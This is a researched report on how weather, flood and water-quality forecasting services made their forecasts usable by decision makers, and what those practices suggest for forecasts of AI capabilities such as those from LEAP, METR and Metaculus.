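# Making AI Forecasts Usable by Decision Makers: What Weather, Flood and Water-Quality Forecasting Services Show

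## Background: forecasts, decisions and the AI case

Weather, flood and water-quality services issue new forecasts every day or every few days, send them to decision makers, and later compare them with what happened. Decision makers mostly receive forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) in other forms.

Each morning, a flood manager at a European river authority can open a map from the European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) that shows the probability of a flood in the next ten days for any river that drains more than 50 square kilometres. EFAS forecasts run on the computers of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF's *Flood Summary Products* defines a flood on this map as a flow above the level that the river exceeds on average once in five years. When the Ems, Weser and Elbe basins flooded in the winter of 2023/24, EFAS sent out 17 notifications. Assessors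 later reviewed their accuracy, clarity and timeliness in *European flood awareness system*, available from PreventionWeb.

An official advising a minister on AI may read the *State of AI Report 2026*. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital publishes it each autumn, and the last of this year's nine predictions for the coming twelve months is "AGI 2027". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely a machine that can do most of the mental work people do. Benaich is more careful than many forecasters, since he scores his own predictions a year later; he counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among last year's ten. But the prediction doesn't define AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, so it is hard to see how anyone will score it. The official might also come across the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research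 Institute. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost, and its median date is 2050. The official cannot work out what to do this year from either date.

### The vocabulary of a forecast

The chance of rain is a familiar *probability forecast*. In *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?*, the National Weather Service explains that a 30 percent chance of showers on Tuesday in the United States means a 30 percent chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain (about a quarter of a millimetre) will fall at a particular point between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. The percentage doesn't measure how hard or how long it will rain. A probability forecast needs a defined event and a defined period as well as a percentage, whereas "AGI 2027" gives only a period.

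*Lead time* is the time between the issue of a forecast and the event it concerns. A forecast issued on Monday evening for rain on Tuesday morning has a lead time of about twelve hours, which is long enough to pack an umbrella but not to move a wedding. Users need different lead times for different actions, and the lead time a forecaster can offer depends on what is being forecast. Weather forecasts have a fairly hard limit because the atmosphere is chaotic, and most of the information in its starting state is lost after about two weeks, according to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026).

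Forecasters deal with that chaos by running an *ensemble*, a set of model runs from slightly different starting points. ECMWF does 51 runs, one from the best available data and 50 with small changes to the starting conditions and the model. If 36 of the 51 put tomorrow's temperature above 30 degrees, the simplest estimate of the chance is about 70%. The spread of the runs also shows how far ahead the forecast is useful. According to its *Fact sheet* on ensemble forecasting, ECMWF issued its first operational forecasts in 1979, without any estimate of uncertainty, and did not issue ensembles until 1992.

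A single day's weather cannot show whether a 30% chance of rain was the right forecast. MPR News (2011), in *Understanding precipitation probabilities or POPs*, gives a July evening in Minneapolis and St Paul as a good example of a 30 percent chance. Storms passed on either side of the ballpark, an airfield in St Paul measured rain, and the international airport got none. Neither the rain at the airfield nor the dry weather at the airport showed that 30% was wrong. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain, on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance, and so on for every probability she uses. Checking this takes many forecasts. Weather services often use "reliable" to mean the same thing.

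Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. The *base rate* of an event is how often it happens over the long run, and MPR News puts the base rate of showers on a July day in the Twin Cities at about 30%. A forecaster who said 30% every morning in July would be calibrated but would not help a family choose a day for a picnic. Suppose a second forecaster says 80% on ten days of the month and 5% on the other 21, and it rains on eight of the ten and one of the 21. She is calibrated too, and the month's nine wet days match the base rate, but a family that picks one of her 5% days stays dry 20 times out of 21. Her *skill* is this improvement over a simple reference, here the base rate. Skill is zero when a forecaster does no better than the reference and negative when she does worse. An event that has never happened, such as the arrival of AGI, has no record from which to count a base rate.

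### Three environmental services

Weather forecasts cover periods from the next few hours to the coming season. ECMWF, which works "with and for 35 nations", issues ensemble forecasts up to 15 days ahead and has just started an experimental ensemble that extends to six weeks. Forecasters can say less as the lead time grows. On 29 November 2026 the experimental system forecast that Christmas week would be about 1°C warmer than normal across most of Europe, and ECMWF asked users to read that as a shift in the odds rather than a precise forecast. Shenolikar, Ruti and Chung, writing in *Eos* in 2025, list some of the customers for weather forecasts: farmers timing fertiliser and watering, energy companies matching wind and solar output to demand, builders deciding when to pour concrete, and airlines avoiding ice and turbulence. Much of this forecasting now uses machine learning, and ECMWF (2026)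 upgraded its physics-based and AI systems on the same day in May. Using AI to forecast the weather is different from forecasting what AI will be able to do.

The flood services predict how much water rivers will carry. EFAS covers Europe up to 15 days ahead, and the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS) covers the world up to 30. EFAS has been operational since 2012. According to ECMWF's *EFAS and GloFAS*, it has more than 900 registered users in 70 hydrological and civil protection services, and GloFAS has over 6,000 users, including water authorities, hydropower companies and aid organisations. GloFAS is meant to complement local forecasts, but many countries have none. In *Daily ensemble river discharge reforecasts and real-time forecasts*, Harrigan, Zsoter and colleagues (2023) measured its skill by rerunning the system over 20 past years. Up to 15 days ahead, it beat "persistence",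 the assumption that the river stays as it is today, in over 93% of catchments. From 16 to 30 days, it beat the usual flow for the season in over 80%. At the longer lead times it had no skill, or negative skill, in large parts of tropical Africa, on the western coast of South America and in snowy northern catchments. The service shows skill as a layer on the forecast map. The percentages probably overstate GloFAS's skill somewhat, because Harrigan and colleagues scored it against a modelled reconstruction of past flows, which also supplied the forecasts' starting points, and not against river gauges.

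Water-quality forecasting is younger and more local. *A Near‐Term Iterative Forecasting System Successfully Predicts Reservoir Hydrodynamics and Partitions Uncertainty* (Thomas, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2020) describes FLARE, a system built for a drinking-water reservoir in Virginia. Each day FLARE corrects its model with sensor readings of water temperature at several depths, then runs it 16 days forward under an ensemble of weather forecasts. Temperature matters because in summer the reservoir separates into a warm upper layer and a cold lower one, where nutrients and metals build up. When the layers mix in autumn, water quality gets worse. A manager who knows the date in advance can prepare, for instance by drawing water from another depth. Over 475 days, the typical error near the surface was 1.13°C a week ahead and 1.62°C at 16 days. FLARE also predicted the start of autumn mixing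 4 to 14 days ahead in both years of the trial. Two autumns are a small sample, but the temperature forecasts were tested on hundreds of days. The current version of the software forecasts up to 35 days ahead, according to the user guide on the ecosyste.ms page for *FLAREr*.

Toxic algae in Lake Erie can force towns to add treatment to their drinking water and close beaches. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration forecasts the whole season's bloom in early summer. *Moderate harmful algal bloom predicted for western Lake Erie* (2026) gives an expected severity of 3.5 for 2026, with a likely range of 3 to 4.5, on an index where anything over 7 is particularly severe. During the season the agency adds five-day outlooks of where the algae will drift and how concentrated they will be. Operators of water treatment plants also want to know how deep the algae lie, since their intakes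 usually sit below the surface. The seasonal and five-day forecasts suit different decisions, because the seasonal index doesn't show where the algae are on a given day. The *Lake Erie Harmful Algal Bloom Forecast* (2026) for 12 July reported a negligible bloom in the western basin, where the main one usually forms, and a possible one in the central basin, which in most years stays clear until later.

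### What AI forecasts predict and how people make them

Some AI forecasts concern test scores. In spring 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast near-term results on a benchmark from the research organisation METR, which measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Other forecasts give dates for capabilities, as both AGI forecasts do, and others give chances of harm. In 2022 the same institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks to humanity, including AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 near-term questions that had come due by mid-2025.

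The simplest way to make such a forecast is to extend a trend. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known success. In 1995 the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the strongest chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess was easy to forecast in one respect, because everyone accepted the rating scale. Most attempts before 2020 tried to forecast something vaguer, such as "high-level machine intelligence", which had no such scale, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues judge that most of them did badly.

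When there is no usable trend, forecasters ask people for their judgment. A survey asks them once, while the Delphi method asks in rounds and shows participants a summary of everyone's answers before they answer again. LEAP, a standing panel, puts monthly rounds of questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). A good record in forecasting geopolitics has not guaranteed accurate forecasts of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did over the past 18 months.

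Forecasting platforms let anyone answer the questions. *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) divides the procedure into three steps: write a question with clear criteria for settling it, collect numerical estimates, and later check whose were most accurate. Forecasters on Metaculus earn a public score. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket they bet money, and the price serves as the group's probability. One Metaculus question asks whether the United States will restrict computing capacity before 2050, so the format can cover policy as well as technology.

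A scenario is a detailed, dated story of how events might unfold. The best known is *AI 2027*, from a group called the AI Futures Project, and its writers now use it partly as a yardstick for real progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) considers an estimate by METR that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up coming from AI itself. The group calculates that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had earlier given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. Everyone in the group now thinks such an AI is likely to arrive in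 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress.

AI forecasts are therefore not all one-off reports. LEAP and the AI Futures Project both revise theirs regularly, so the official in the example could have new numbers every month, but those numbers would be about different events. Benaich does not define AGI, LEAP defines it by a test of breadth and cost, and the AI Futures Project's milestone concerns research inside AI companies. The gap between 2027 and 2050 comes partly from disagreement about the pace of progress and partly from differences in what people are forecasting. The EFAS map, by contrast, uses the same definition of a five-year flood for every river authority.

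### Two decisions

Two of the many decisions such forecasts might serve recur in discussions of AI. First, a government may adopt a *policy trigger*, a rule agreed in advance that ties a stated forecast or measurement to a stated action. For example, a hypothetical law might require AI developers to report to a regulator once the forecast chance of some defined capability within two years passes 20%. The second decision falls to the companies that build the models, usually called labs. Several have published safety frameworks, which are policies on assessing and limiting severe risks. These frameworks include *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the lab says it needs stronger safeguards. One example is the level at which a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon.

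Lead time matters for both. A lab can need months to put new security measures in place, so it may start too late if it waits until a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold. Similarly, the reservoir manager benefits much more from a warning a week before the layers mix than from learning that they have mixed. A government needs even more time if it must first pass a law.

In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted experts who ranked making forecasts "action-guiding" among the most important problems in AI forecasting. Environmental forecasters have worked on the same problem for decades. Which of their practices made forecasts usable, and which of those can also work for AI, where the event may happen only once and forecasters do not yet agree on what it is?

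## Operational: how a research model becomes a service

Environmental forecasters call a forecast "operational" once it has left the research stage. Lofton, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *Progress and opportunities in advancing near-term forecasting of freshwater quality*, use the word for a forecast that somebody keeps updating and keeps sending to its users. That is a thin definition, and weather and flood services do a good deal more. Adding their habits to it gives seven marks that an outsider can check:

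- a fixed schedule: the forecast comes out at stated times, even when there is little to report
- a named user: a particular office or group receives it and has a decision to make with it
- a defined product: the event, place, period and format stay the same from one issue to the next
- a fallback: users know what they will get if the data or the model fail
- version control: forecasters record each change of method and its date
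- an archive: they keep every forecast as they issued it
- someone accountable: a known organisation answers for the forecast and decides when to change or stop it

In the early years of computer forecasting, some forecasts had all seven and were still poor, while others were good and published in a journal but had none of them.

In 1950 a team that included the meteorologist Jule Charney and the mathematician John von Neumann made four weather forecasts on ENIAC, an early computer. Lynch's *The ENIAC Forecasts* recreated them and found that all four had some skill. The team published its results, but four forecasts were too few for anyone to plan around. By 1955 a joint unit of the US Weather Bureau, Air Force and Navy was issuing computer forecasts twice a day. These "offered no competition" to forecasts made by hand, according to NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, and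 useful skill came only around 1958. NOAA's *Our History* gives the same account but says that the unit had no operational model until 1958. The first page counts forecasting as operational from the start of the schedule, and the second from when forecasters could use the output.

The years of poor model forecasts seem to have been useful. *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction* credits running the model daily with quickly exposing its problems and forcing practical fixes. The risk to the public was small because forecasters kept making their own forecasts by hand, which served as a fallback.

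The British Met Office waited longer. All Our Yesterdays' *November 2, 1965* (2025) quotes the recollections of the official who ended the wait. After arriving on 1 October 1965, he noticed that the experimental computer forecasts for aircraft crossing the Atlantic were consistently more accurate than forecasts extrapolated from hand-drawn charts. He ordered computer forecasts twice a day from 2 November, although some senior colleagues wanted a longer trial, and invited the press to watch. "Fortunately the first forecast was excellent," he wrote. This is one man's account of a decision that turned out well, but he had evidence comparing the new method with the old one, and he was personally responsible for the decision.

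### Rain probabilities in the United States

The same year, the Weather Bureau began moving its rain forecasts from words to percentages. Its office in Roswell, New Mexico, had issued numerical probabilities as early as 1920, and a private service in Hartford, Connecticut, was already issuing them. In June 1965 George Cressman, the Bureau's director of national meteorological services, wrote to his regional directors that nobody knew how accurate forecasts could become, or how accurate the public needed them to be. In the meantime, he wrote, the Bureau should tell people how uncertain its forecasts were, and he thought probabilities were the most practical way to do that.

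The Bureau had its forecasters practise in private before it published rain probabilities. *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (Diemer, 1966), which reprints Cressman's memo, describes the trial in the western states. From October 1965 to March 1966, six forecast centres and 26 local stations produced rain probabilities every day, "not for public release". Most stations issued them four times a day, for five periods that together covered the next 72 hours. Each probability was the chance of at least 0.01 inch of rain at the official gauge, and forecasters had to choose from 13 permitted values between 0 and 100%. The regional office scored the forecasts against climatology, the weather service's name for the base rate, and sent the scores to the stations each month.

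Averaged over the stations, local forecasts beat climatology by 21% for the first 36 hours and by 6% for the next 36, while the centres' guidance to the stations beat it by 14% and 3%. Forecasters were better at low probabilities than at high ones, which they used too often. Skill varied a lot between stations, so Diemer advised against a single cut-off beyond which every station should copy the centre's numbers.

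The trial already had most of the seven marks. When 16 more stations joined in January, each had to return a signed slip confirming that it understood the instructions, and four stations were told to use their nearest neighbour's climatology. Forecasters set the percentages mainly by judgment, using whatever objective aids they had. This is relevant to AI forecasts, which still usually rely on judgment. The Weather Bureau built a public probability service on human judgment more than 25 years before it had ensembles.

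Percentages reached the public in the spring of 1966, according to *The Effect of Varying the Probability Threshold for Mentioning Precipitation* (1973). Other accounts date the programme to 1965, when the trial began. The Bureau also required forecasters to mention rain in the accompanying wording once its chance reached 30%, just above its normal frequency of 20 to 25% in the eastern states.

Forecasters and the public both resisted probability forecasts at first (Murphy and Winkler, 1973, *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*). *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports a 1972 survey answered by 689 National Weather Service forecasters. About half said that how they thought the public would read their forecasts affected the forecasts they gave. Some of these forecasters shifted their numbers towards a definite yes or no, and others towards the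 base rate. Many also used their own definitions of the event, although the Weather Service had defined its product in 1965. In a winter experiment in St Louis, 14 forecasters gave the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. The chance for the whole area cannot be lower than the chance at a gauge inside it, but on 59 of 770 occasions the forecasters gave it a lower figure.

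By 1980 most people involved accepted the use of percentages in precipitation forecasts, but some meteorologists still wanted to drop them, arguing that the public misunderstood them. In response, Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, asked 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, what such forecasts meant. Respondents had much more trouble understanding what event was being forecast than understanding the percentage.

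### Ensembles and parallel runs

When ECMWF and the US weather centre introduced ensembles in 1992, both kept their single forecasts. Users could go on as before and look at the spread of the ensemble when they were ready.

Weather services usually run a new method beside the old one for a while before switching to it. In September 1968 the Weather Bureau began sending its offices forecasts that it had derived statistically from computer output. It called them experimental because forecasters had not yet evaluated them. An improved version replaced the hand-made guidance in March 1970. Running both systems costs more, but it lets forecasters see the new method's failures before they have to depend on it.

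Each replacement also interrupts the record of forecast skill, because last year's scores belong to a model that is no longer in use. NOAA's *Historical List of Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit* and successor models lists each distinctly new US operational model since 1955, though it leaves out many smaller changes. A dated list shows when the record was interrupted. To get scores for the current model over past years, services use a hindcast (or reforecast), in which they run the model over those years with only the information that was available at the time. The GloFAS skill figures were produced this way.

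Forecasters who work by judgment cannot go back and forecast 2024 as though they did not know how it turned out. For AI forecasts that rest on judgment, the only evidence of skill is therefore an archive of forecasts saved when they were made.

### Floods: a decade of trial

The floods on the Elbe and the Danube in August 2002 prompted the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to start developing EFAS, a flood forecast for the whole continent. From the mid-2000s, national flood services received its forecasts as a trial and compared them with their own. EFAS became operational in 2012. GloFAS, which the Joint Research Centre and ECMWF built together, ran daily as a trial from 2011 and became operational in 2018.

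In EFAS, the national services supplied river measurements and kept the authority to warn the public, neither of which a research group could have done for them. EFAS notifications go to national authorities, which weigh them against their own forecasts and decide what to tell people. EFAS could therefore offer early and rather uncertain information without competing with the services whose cooperation it needed. Several organisations share the work of running EFAS. ECMWF does the computing, and others collect data or send out the notifications.

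Flood forecasting also had a head start in funding. Lofton and colleagues attribute much of its strength to long-term government funding for river sensors and to the public agencies and centres set up to forecast water levels. Even so, they think managers do not yet fully use the forecasts in their routine decisions.

### Water quality: good forecasts, few services

Water-quality forecasters have had less of both. Lofton and colleagues found 507 papers published since 2017 that predicted some future condition of fresh water. Of these, 424 dealt with quantity, such as river flow, and only 83 with quality. Only 16 of the 83 included forecasts for about ten years ahead or less and also reported their uncertainty.

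Lofton and colleagues conclude that current systems can predict water temperature, dissolved oxygen and algal blooms or toxins five days ahead with reasonable accuracy. In one lake, forecasts up to five days ahead beat a baseline model by roughly 24 to 44% for oxygen, 51 to 76% for phosphorus and 3 to 32% for ammonium, on a standard score for probability forecasts. The evidence is thin, though. Five of the 16 papers gave no numerical assessment, only three compared their main model with a simple baseline such as "the same as today", and the toxin forecasts for Lake Erie had been tested on a single summer.

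The 16 papers do much worse when judged by the features of a service. Only two systems, the reservoir system FLARE and one for Lake Geneva, ran automatically. The Lake Geneva system's website had about 1,000 visitors a day in the summer of 2019. Three papers reported an archive. Nearly all gave better water management as their purpose, but only six, covering four systems, named anyone who might use the forecast.

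Lofton and colleagues found few operational systems partly because they counted journal papers. Agencies often don't write up their services for journals, and the search missed NOAA's forecasts for Lake Erie. Some water utilities don't publicize their systems for fear of cyberattack. The bigger reason is that an operational system needs staff and maintenance for as long as people rely on it, while a research grant ends after a few years. Better models alone would not solve this. Lofton and colleagues want separate funding to hand working systems over from universities to agencies or companies.

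### Machine-learning weather models as a live test

Machine-learning weather models learn from decades of past weather and forecast without solving the equations of physics, though most still need a physics-based system to supply their starting conditions. By 2023 several had achieved impressive scores in published results, and weather services had to decide what else to require before relying on them.

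*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 29 US forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023. The researchers chose offices and job roles at random from regions that get severe storms or coastal fog, and showed each forecaster a prototype product. Twelve of the 29 did not hear the words "AI" or "machine learning" until the end. None of the twelve thought worse of the product when they learned it used AI, and some thought better of it.

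No one in the 29 interviews opposed using AI in forecasting, though Wirz and colleagues add that opponents may have declined to take part or not wanted to tell the researchers. Forecasters mostly asked how well a product verified and whether it helped with the forecasts they found hard. Some also wanted to know what data it was trained on, and many wanted to use it themselves before judging it. One said that good verification would not be enough without "a bit of a peek under the hood".

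Several of them expected the models to miss rare extremes, which hardly appear in the training data. One would trust a physics-based model over a machine-learning model trained on a single example of an extreme in the county concerned. Others feared that colleagues would use a product outside the conditions it was trained on, or that AI would take over their jobs. Several also believed that a machine-learning model keeps learning from each forecast it makes, but developers usually train it, freeze it, and perhaps retrain it later, which makes it possible to record which version produced a given forecast.

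McGovern, in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*, draws on this and related studies to describe how forecasters come to trust new guidance. They learn what it is, explore it away from the job, and then watch it in real time on shift, though these phases can overlap. She also reports a spring 2024 trial in which forecasters and researchers compared seven-day forecasts from three machine-learning models with those from the main US physics-based model, the Global Forecast System. They rated the physics-based model best on 11 of 20 days and Google DeepMind's GraphCast best on four, although the two models' average ratings were statistically similar. Participants preferred the physics-based model more often than it had the best objective scores, probably because its maps had more realistic detail. The machine-learning models were also less consistent from one run to the next.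 Participants were impressed by them but thought they were not ready for operations.

ECMWF began running its own machine-learning model beside its physics-based one in 2023, made it operational in February 2025, and still runs both. Much like the statistical guidance of 1968, the new model ran publicly for a period beside a system that forecasters already knew.

### Three standing AI forecasting efforts

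Among AI forecasts, LEAP comes closest to running on the schedule of a service. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in 2025 and planned to question it every month for three years. Its experts come from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy. Each question has a stated way of settling it. But the questions change from round to round, so an official who cares about one event will not get a new forecast for it every month. Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* gives the aim as improving decisions on "high-stakes issues", which does not yet identify a user.

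METR's time-horizon series, the task-length benchmark described earlier, measures what AI models can do now, so it is closer to a river gauge than to a flood forecast. METR adds estimates as companies release new models, not on fixed dates. It handles versions well. When it changed its set of test tasks in January 2026, it gave the new series its own version number and re-estimated earlier models on the new tasks, much as a flood service reruns a new model over past years.

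Metaculus forecasts are always available, but they are only as current as the forecasters' last visits. The site keeps the history of each forecast. If events make the criteria for settling a question unworkable, the site can annul the question, which protects the forecasters' scores but leaves an official who was waiting for the answer without one.

| Mark | LEAP | METR's time horizons | Metaculus |
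|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Yes, monthly | No, follows model releases | No, forecasters update when they like |
| Named user | No | No | Not for most AI questions |
| Defined product | Partly, since questions change between rounds | Yes, but a measurement | Yes, question by question |
| Fallback | None apparent | None apparent | Partly, by annulling questions |
| Version control | Partly, since the panel itself can change | Yes | Partly, since the crowd changes daily |
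| Archive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone accountable | Yes, for the method | Yes, for the method | Yes, for settling questions |

All three keep a record and have an organisation backing them. They are weakest on named users and fallbacks, the criteria that concern the people who receive the forecasts. A fallback matters little while nobody depends on the forecast, but a government that had written a LEAP probability into a policy trigger would need one, because the panel's plan covers three years and a law usually lasts longer.

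## Co-design: building the forecast with its users

In co-design, the people who will act on a forecast help to build it. They help choose the event to forecast, the lead time, the format and the hour at which the forecast arrives, and they can ask for changes once it is running. In a consultation, forecasters invite comments after they have settled most of these things. Forecasters can also publish a dashboard, a web page with the latest forecast, without speaking to any users.

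### What makes users take up a forecast

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied why decision makers use some scientific information and ignore the rest. They compared water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries, and concluded that information has to meet three conditions at once. It must be *salient*, or relevant to a choice the user faces and available in time for it. A farmer needs to know when the rains will start as well as how much will fall. It must also be *credible*, meaning that users judge it scientifically sound. They often cannot check this themselves, so they go by who produced the information, and later by whether it turned out right. Finally, it must be *legitimate*, meaning that users think the process was fair and took account of their interests.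 *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) gives the same three conditions and adds that successful systems translate and mediate between scientists and decision makers.

Users can disagree about whether the same work meets the conditions. State officials may trust a survey of an aquifer because the state's best geologists did it, while local landowners dismiss it because the geologists don't know the conditions on their land. Cash and colleagues also argue that each condition has a minimum, and that a forecast that falls below any one of them will probably fail, however well it does on the other two. They do not say what the minimums are, so the framework is better at explaining failures than at predicting them.

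The forecasting case concerns El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall across much of the world. In 1994 US agencies, the universities of Hawaii and Guam and local authorities set up a centre to forecast its effects on the US-affiliated Pacific islands. The centre met regularly with water managers, farmers, emergency officials and the fishing industry. Local staff supplied rain and streamflow readings, and the centre's forecasts could distinguish one side of an island from the other. Southern Africa had no such organisation. Farmers there got the forecasts late, did not know how to interpret them and might not have been able to act on them anyway. This last problem weakens the comparison, because a farmer who cannot afford different seed gains little from a forecast, even if its makers consult her carefully.

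### FLARE in Virginia

Carey, Woelmer and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing lake and reservoir water quality management with near-term, iterative ecological forecasting*, describe how they built FLARE with the managers of Falling Creek, a Virginia reservoir about nine metres deep. In summer its bottom layer can run out of oxygen, and the sediment then releases nutrients and metals. The Western Virginia Water Authority installed equipment that adds oxygen to the deep water. It works, but the authority pays for the oxygen whether or not the reservoir needs it. The managers therefore had to decide repeatedly whether to add oxygen, weighing the expense against the risk of nutrients and metals entering the water.

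The researchers first met with the managers several times to learn what worried them. The managers raised two concerns, the autumn mixing of the water layers and the running of the oxygen equipment, so the team forecast water temperature first and oxygen next. The researchers then watched staff work in the treatment plant and decided to email the forecast at the start of the morning shift. Finally, they drew the daily forecast graphic and revised it over several rounds of comments. Managers gave more useful comments when shown several sample graphics than when asked what they wanted.

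The system runs through the same steps every day:

1. Sensors record the weather on the dam every minute and the main inflow stream every ten minutes. Others measure the water temperature at each metre of depth, and oxygen at three depths. Small computers at the reservoir send the readings to an online store each morning.
2. A lake model simulates the past 24 hours 441 times, with slightly different starting conditions and settings in each run. The software adds random noise to every run to allow for flaws in the model itself.
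3. A statistical method, the ensemble Kalman filter, compares the 441 runs with the sensor readings and adjusts both the simulated lake and some of the model's settings to fit them better. Forecasters call this step data assimilation.
4. The 441 corrected runs continue 16 days into the future. Each uses one of the 21 weather forecasts in a US ensemble, adjusted to local conditions.
5. The software turns the results into a graphic, emails it to the managers and saves the forecast.

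The graphic shows the chance that the layers will mix within 16 days, calculated as the share of runs in which they do. The team chose this format because it resembles a chance-of-rain forecast.

For oxygen, the team produced two forecasts each day, one with the equipment at full power for the next 16 days and one with it off. On 3 June 2019 the bottom water had no oxygen. The team forecast that it would stay that way with the equipment off and recover within 16 days with it on. The managers turned it on that day, and the readings followed the forecast closely. On 18 June, after two weeks of operation, the team forecast that the oxygen would run out again within 16 days if the equipment stopped, but the managers stopped it that day. By 2 November the choice hardly mattered, probably because the layers had already mixed. Carey and colleagues knew of no other lake forecast that showed managers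 the likely results of their own options up to 16 days ahead. But they did not measure how often the forecasts changed the managers' decisions. The managers may have stopped the equipment on 18 June as a considered risk, to save money, or without looking at the email.

FLARE's temperature forecasts have a longer record, which includes early warning of two autumn mixings. Thomas and colleagues found a typical error near the bottom of 0.87°C a week ahead and 1.20°C at 16 days, smaller than near the surface. They also found that uncertainty at most depths came mainly from the weather forecasts, so a better local weather forecast would have helped more than a better lake model. The exception was near the bottom in summer, where uncertainty came mainly from the lake model.

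After two years, Carey and colleagues drew seven lessons, most of which concern people and upkeep. The project needed field ecologists, computer scientists, modellers, social scientists and the managers themselves, with meetings at least every two weeks. Computing took more effort than they had expected, partly because the servers were more than 1,000 kilometres from the sensors. They learned to decide in advance which failures mattered, since the system could run without one thermometer but losing an oxygen sensor could make the forecast much worse. Only a few people tended to know how to run the system, so the team kept a shared manual in case someone left. They also recommend planning early for the end of research funding, since a utility that took over the system might need a lasting partnership with the developers. For some utilities, the savings won't cover the cost of sensors and salaries,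 so Carey and colleagues advise comparing the two first.

### Other lakes

FLARE has since been tried on a much larger lake, where managers face a different decision. *Forecasting with FLARE*, by Sims, Olsson and colleagues, reports a 2025 prototype for Lake Alexandrina in South Australia, where the River Murray nears the sea. Managers there control how much water the lake releases to the ocean through five barrages, and they have to keep its level within a range and its salinity under a legal target. The prototype forecasts level, salinity and temperature up to 30 days ahead for current, higher and lower releases. It showed that releases affect salinity most when little river water is coming in, and that the lake's level depends more on releases than on changes in inflow. River water takes 7 to 22 days to reach the lake from the state border. For forecast days beyond that travel time, the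 team had to estimate inflow from the state's water entitlement and past deliveries, a problem that did not arise in Virginia.

Two of the seven authors work for the state's environment department, so the user took part in the research. The forecasts also appear on a public dashboard, where residents can compare the barrage options. Sims and colleagues describe a demonstration, though, and don't report that it changed any barrage decision.

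*Use of Machine Learning in the Aquatic Sciences* (Steele, 2026) describes a similar tool for Shadow Mountain Reservoir in Colorado, built with staff of the water supplier. It uses machine learning to forecast water temperature a week ahead, and staff can use it to test different water deliveries. At seven days, its skill relative to a forecast of no change was 0.62 near the surface and 0.78 for the average over depth, where 1 is perfect. Steele also ran the tool over the summer of 2025 and estimated that the way staff had operated the system had cooled the water by nearly 3 degrees near the surface and 4 degrees on average over depth. Users can therefore estimate the effects of their past decisions, though the accuracy of those estimates depends on the model.

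Co-design is harder for Lake Erie's bloom forecasts because they have many kinds of users. A swimmer needs to know where the algae will be at the surface on Saturday. A treatment plant draws its water from deeper in the lake, and its operator may have to change the dose of chemicals that remove toxins. A town setting its summer budget may need only the seasonal forecast. FLARE's team could design one email for one treatment plant, but co-design on Lake Erie has to start by choosing which user's decision each product will support.

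### England's flood officers

In November 2008, the Environment Agency, which warns people in England about river floods, started a project to introduce probability forecasts for rivers. Almost ten years later, in summer 2018, a research team interviewed six of the duty officers who would have to use them. Arnal, Anspoks and colleagues (2020), in *Are we talking just a bit of water out of bank?*, report that the officers knew very little about the new system, although at least one was helping to set it up.

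Since the winter of 2013/14 the agency had used two scenarios for the next five days, a "best estimate" and a "reasonable worst case". One officer runs the river models and passes on the results, and a second decides whether to warn the public. Arnal and colleagues interviewed these officers in pairs at three centres. Under the agency's guidance, officers were to base warnings on the best estimate, but they mostly waited for the latest rain and river readings. One explained that a warning issued on a forecast was likely to score badly, because the forecast flood doesn't always happen. The agency keeps a database that rates each warning by whether a flood followed, though it does not grade its officers.

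The officers who run the models expected little change, and some looked forward to showing how sure they were. The warning officers were more worried, because they must either issue a warning or not. One felt that probability forecasts would mean "everyone else just pushing things down the line" to the last person. The officer added that local councils must justify the cost of weekend standby staff and can be blamed whether or not they spend the money. Duty officers volunteer for the role alongside their ordinary jobs, and the officer thought some would quit the role if the pressure grew.

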